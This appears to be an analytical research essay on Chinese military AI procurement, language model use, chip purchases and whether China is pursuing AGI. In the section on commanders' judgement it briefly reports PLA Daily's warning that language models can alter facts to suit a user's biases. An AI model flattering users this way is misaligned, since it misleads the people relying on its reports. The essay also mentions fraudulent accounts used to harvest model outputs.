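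Probasco and colleagues do not count the requests by use. They argue that counts could mislead, because many requests involve several tasks and some give too little detail to classify. This is a fair reason, but without counts readers cannot check their statements about which uses the PLA emphasizes. For example, they conclude that the PLA is concentrating on American advantages at sea and in space, although they found few requests for AI to monitor objects in space. Readers cannot make their own counts either, because the study withholds the source documents. McFaul and colleagues, by contrast, print many contract titles in Chinese and name the winners.

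### Experiments, or scattered projects?

Most of the RFPs had small budgets, many set deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying many ideas cheaply, with low expectations for each, to learn quickly what works. But the same facts could also mean that hundreds of units and laboratories each buy something small, receive a demonstration and a report, and never pass anything on to combat units.

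Some of the purchases were certainly experiments. In the award data, Beijing University of Technology won a contract for a "proof-of-concept prototype" of navigation hardware for swarms, and Tsinghua University won one for a prototype system to model the behaviour of cooperating agents. Rapid iteration would also require someone to test the prototype, change the design and order a better one, and neither study traces a project through those steps. A six-month deadline shows only that the buyer wanted delivery soon, perhaps because the job was simple or the budget was about to expire.

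The absence of major weapons doesn't help decide between the two readings, because the PLA would buy those elsewhere in either case. Many of the RFPs required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which would exclude some of the newest firms. This counts somewhat against Probasco and colleagues' reading, since a military eager to experiment might be expected to relax that rule, and they themselves see it as a handicap.

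Of the suppliers that won contracts in 2023 and 2024, 78% won only once. This is consistent with scattered projects that didn't usually lead to further work, but it is not strong evidence, because successful suppliers may receive later contracts in secret, and a project may move to a different company. The records also include 9,000 requests and only 2,857 awards. This doesn't establish that two-thirds of requests came to nothing, because one purchase can produce both a notice of intent and a tender, and some award notices are missing.

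Many purchases were probably put to regular use. One request for base security listed more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. A trial would not need 1,000 cameras, and face recognition at a gate is mature technology. A purchase like this is among the most likely to end up in daily use, though it would do little to help China win a war.

*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by the CSET researchers Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, makes stronger claims than their report from the previous month, which said that the RFPs do not reveal whether the proposals led to workable systems that the PLA adopted. The article says that "the PLA is delivering" and that its projects amount to a transformation of the whole force rather than a set of isolated programmes. But its first example is that the PLA "is developing" drone swarms, which doesn't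 show that it has delivered them. The article also describes serious hurdles, including a shortage of combat data and the difficulty of training operators not to destroy their own side's drones. It argues that even failed systems will speed up the PLA's learning. That may be true, but only if the people who ran a failed project tell those planning the next one what they learned, and the notices contain no evidence on whether they do.

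In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick were more careful and acknowledged that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. They promised further studies of the PLA's requests for language models and for computing power. CSET listed neither among its recent publications in early October 2026.

Better evidence of fielding comes from outside the notices. McFaul and colleagues report that the Rocket Force has flown Sichuan Tengden's TB-001 drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. They call the drone one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. So at least one nontraditional vendor has got a product into regular use, although a drone of that size is a far bigger undertaking than most of the projects in the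 RFPs. The evidence for decision support is weaker. In August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources, according to Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). The system is presumably further along than a six-month prototype, but its unveiling doesn't establish that any air unit uses it to plan strikes.

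## Language models, chips and whether China is betting on AGI

Since at least October 2024, PLA buyers have asked for large language models by name. A model such as DeepSeek can translate, write software and summarise reports, so these purchases are hard to classify as either narrow AI or AGI. Some of the companies that make these models say they are trying to build AGI.

### Models the PLA asked for by name

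Most of the known examples come from McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 article and a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, published on 20 November 2026. IANS summarised the committees' report.

| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Use on a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | Cyber training range in Anhui Province |
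| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths and images |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May (probably 2026) | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax | Developing software and AI agents |
| 2 July (probably 2026) | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
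| 10 July (probably 2026) | DeepSeek | Cyber training range |

IANS gives no year for the last three, but the order of its account suggests 2026. McFaul and Bresnick also describe undated requests for DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda.

The two notices for cyber ranges, where personnel practise on computer systems, share some distinctive phrases. They may belong to one project, or one unit may have copied another's specification, so it isn't safe to count them as two purchases.

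In nearly every case, the buyer plans to use a general model for a particular job. The main exception is the May notice for software and agents that could serve almost any purpose.

All these developers publish model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. The PLA can therefore download a model without a contract with the developer and run it on a network with no internet connection, as the May notice required. A unit that already has suitable servers could do this without publishing a notice, so more units are probably trying language models than the notices show. The notices are also weak evidence of how much the PLA values the models, because trying one costs little.

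The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, but their examples are requests, which show only demand. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, some powerful institutions back the use of DeepSeek while others remain sceptical.

The joint report also describes several visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit, most recently in August 2026. The committees infer from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit have a line of communication, but they don't report what the two sides talked about. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

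The report is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, as the title of the committees' press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), suggests. Chinese military purchasing is a side issue. The two Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Links to the PLA strengthen their case, so they had a reason to pick the most alarming notices. The notices are therefore a poor guide to what a typical PLA unit wants from a language model, though they are no less genuine for that.

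### Requests for American chips

McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced US-designed AI hardware. The modelling project of May 2025 called for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules bar from export to China. In July 2024, another buyer wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer (roughly 10,000 processor cores running for six weeks) from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. The PLA can rent computing power this way without having any chips shipped to it.

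At least some PLA buyers evidently disagree with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who has said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. But many procurement notices require Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from their documents how many American chips the PLA uses.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed a larger collection of records in its press release *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Of the more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 name a specific AI chip. The A100 appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58. These figures count records, not chips or purchases, since one purchase can generate several records and some of the tenders failed.

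One contract in WireScreen's data is far bigger than any in the CSET studies. NUDT, the military's technology university, awarded about $55 million for a cluster of 474 computing nodes, more than the combined value of all the priced AI contracts in the 2020 data. A military betting on AGI would buy computing clusters, so this contract deserves more attention than many smaller ones.

The NUDT cluster is still weak evidence of an AGI programme. A technology university can use a supercomputer for weapons simulation, weather or many other things, and WireScreen doesn't say in its summary what this one is for. The cluster is also small by the standards of leading AI companies. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reported to be using about 36,000 newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia, in a project worth more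 than $2.5 billion. The NUDT cluster cost about a forty-fifth as much. Sixteen H100s are enough to run or adapt an existing model but far too few to train a leading one.

### AI and the commander's judgement

On 30 July 2026, Xi told a meeting of China's top leaders to enhance the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an intelligent military system, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He was calling for wider use of AI, and Xinhua's account does not mention AGI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found a similar emphasis in more than 100 articles from PLA-related publications, which discussed integrating AI into every step between finding a target and striking it.

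Sources disagree about how far AI should make up for weak officers. *China's AI Arsenal*, by CSET researchers, argued that Chinese leaders may want decision support systems because they don't fully trust their commanders. Lim (2026) replied in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, consistently rejects that idea. Lim's keyword search found 45 PLA Daily articles in 2018 that gave the human commander the final decision over AI, and 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of this increase comes from the newspaper writing more about the subject.

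PLA Daily is weak evidence against the CSET view, because an official newspaper could hardly report that the leadership distrusts its officers. Lim acknowledges that the newspaper shows only what the institution is willing to endorse. The two views are also compatible, since software could propose a better plan than an inexperienced officer would, and the officer could still make the decision and take responsibility for it.

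Lim's more important argument is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear may exaggerate how ready their units are, and that a decision support system that uses their reports will then overstate readiness too. In January 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of two of China's most senior generals, leaving only two members on the seven-seat Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Lim gives no example of a PLA system affected by exaggerated reports, but new disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results".

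Software that recognises ships from sensor data is much less exposed to this problem than a general adviser that reads staff reports. Language models may also make the problem worse. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that PLA Daily has warned that they can alter facts to suit a user's biases. These are practical reasons for the PLA to prefer narrow tools in command for now, whatever it thinks of AGI in the long run.

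### From small purchases to a national strategy

One could argue that the PLA's public AI purchases are mostly small and meant for specific tasks, so the PLA is betting on narrow AI, and therefore China is too.

The starting point is largely correct, although the NUDT cluster is an exception. The trouble lies in the conclusions drawn from it.

Public procurement notices would look much the same if China had a secret programme to build frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). The shortage of chips is better evidence against a large secret programme. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that limited access to computing power was holding Chinese laboratories back, and a secret military programme would have to compete with them for the same chips. But the shortage is easing. Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026,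 and the House Select Committee on China says Beijing has approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 that could bring in more than 400,000.

Even a complete record of PLA purchases, including secret ones, might not reveal China's strategy, because companies build the country's frontier models. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government are developing the most capable ones. The joint House report describes state investment funds and subsidised computing power supporting those companies. Beijing could therefore bet heavily on AGI while the PLA spent nothing on it and waited for the results. The PLA already benefits from frontier work that others paid for. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military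 researchers have used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems.

The language model notices are hard to classify because the PLA wants DeepSeek, a general-purpose product, for specific tasks: medical records, cyber training and drone control. Its strategy is easier to judge by whether it is paying to create more capable general models or only to use existing ones. Every notice in the table above is for using existing models. But working with today's models also gives the PLA practice, servers and software that it could later use with something closer to AGI.

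The same argument would be misleading if applied to the United States, whose military also buys tools for bounded tasks. In *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, Liu reported that PLA Daily had pointed to the use of AI for analysing intelligence, identifying targets, and planning and assessing strikes in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. Yet leading American laboratories openly pursue AGI, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, by Chan's account. Military purchasing can therefore look narrow in a country where the private sector is betting on AGI. This doesn't show that China's private sector is making the same bet, since Chinese companies have far less money and computing power.

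### How far the notices should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that China is making a serious, state-backed attempt to build AGI. If it isn't, public notices full of small, narrow projects are very likely, say 95%. If it is, they are still likely, say 85%, because the AGI work would be secret or in companies. After seeing the notices, the reader should believe in the AGI effort with probability

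(0.50 × 0.85) ÷ (0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.47.

So the notices should lower the estimate from 50% to 47%. This assumes that, if an AGI effort existed, there would be an 85% chance of seeing only narrow projects in the notices. If an AGI effort would usually show up in public notices, and that chance were 20%, the estimate would fall to about 17%. The disagreement is therefore about how visible an AGI effort would be, and the secrecy of major PLA programmes suggests that it would not be very visible.

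The thousands of notices are not independent evidence, because the same publishing rules keep large, sensitive projects out of all of them. A twentieth small contract therefore adds almost nothing to the first nineteen. If a reader treated just twenty notices as independent, each with the same 85-to-95 ratio, the estimate would wrongly fall to about 10%.

A public notice for training an enormous general-purpose model would be more informative. On the same invented numbers, the record would include something other than narrow projects 15% of the time if China were pursuing AGI and 5% of the time if it weren't, so finding such a notice would raise the estimated probability that China is pursuing AGI from 50% to 75%.

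### Wide adoption or the frontier

Since the notices settle so little, the case for either view of China's strategy has to rest mostly on other evidence.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) gives a reason to expect that wide adoption will matter most. It compares AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology (one with uses across the whole economy, not to be confused with AGI). Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies change armed forces broadly but after a long delay, and mostly favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry. On this view, enough engineers, good data and reliable networks matter more than being first to build the best model. Records kept on paper and weak radio links, both of which Chinese authors complained about, would then seriously handicap the PLA even if it had excellent models.

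Chinese policy fits this view fairly well. Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI across many sectors. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports that adoption among larger manufacturers passed 30% in 2026, although this figure may not measure the same thing as the targets.

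The House Select Committee's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* emphasises frontier AI instead. It argues that Beijing wants to control every layer of AI, from chipmaking machines to applications, partly to strengthen its military. It cites smuggled chips, Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad, and Anthropic's report that three Chinese laboratories used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. This is strong evidence that Chinese companies want models as good as the best American ones and will take legal risks to get them. It is much weaker evidence that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI, since a government that only wanted good AI in its factories would also want advanced chips and independence from American suppliers.

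Both sides cite Xi's remarks to a Politburo study session in April 2025. The committee uses them as evidence that he wants China to master core AI technologies, while Chan has pointed out that Xi did not mention AGI. Both are right, and the speech is compatible with either strategy. Chinese documents that seem to mention AGI are often ambiguous, because the usual term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI".

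The laboratories are less ambiguous about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI." According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described a route to it in which a model acts in the world and learns from the results. Founders have commercial reasons to talk this way, and they may lack the means to build AGI. The head of Alibaba's Qwen team said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. Mahmood (2026) told the same congressional hearing as Chan that China intends to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, but also thought its ambitions exceeded its abilities.

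Some people in the PLA take AGI seriously too. In January 2025, PLA Daily published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong and Hu of China's National Defense University. One of them designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They use the English abbreviation "AGI", which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. They argue that AGI would differ from ordinary military AI because it would speed up science, and they urge readers to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with it. The article's English translator found no follow-up in PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek. The article shows that the idea had reached senior military educators, but it doesn't show that anyone had funded a programme.

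Rong and Hu's point about science is also the best reply to the comparison with electricity, which couldn't do research. If AGI could do research, it might shorten the long delay Ding and Dafoe expect, and the first country to build it might gain an advantage that wide adoption of older models could not match.

Adoption and frontier development may also conflict less than they seem to. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories publish their models partly because wide use helps improve the next version. Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. If that gap stays small and the laboratories keep publishing, the PLA can have nearly the best AI available without Beijing deciding to pursue AGI. If American models start improving much faster, a lag of several months could matter far more.
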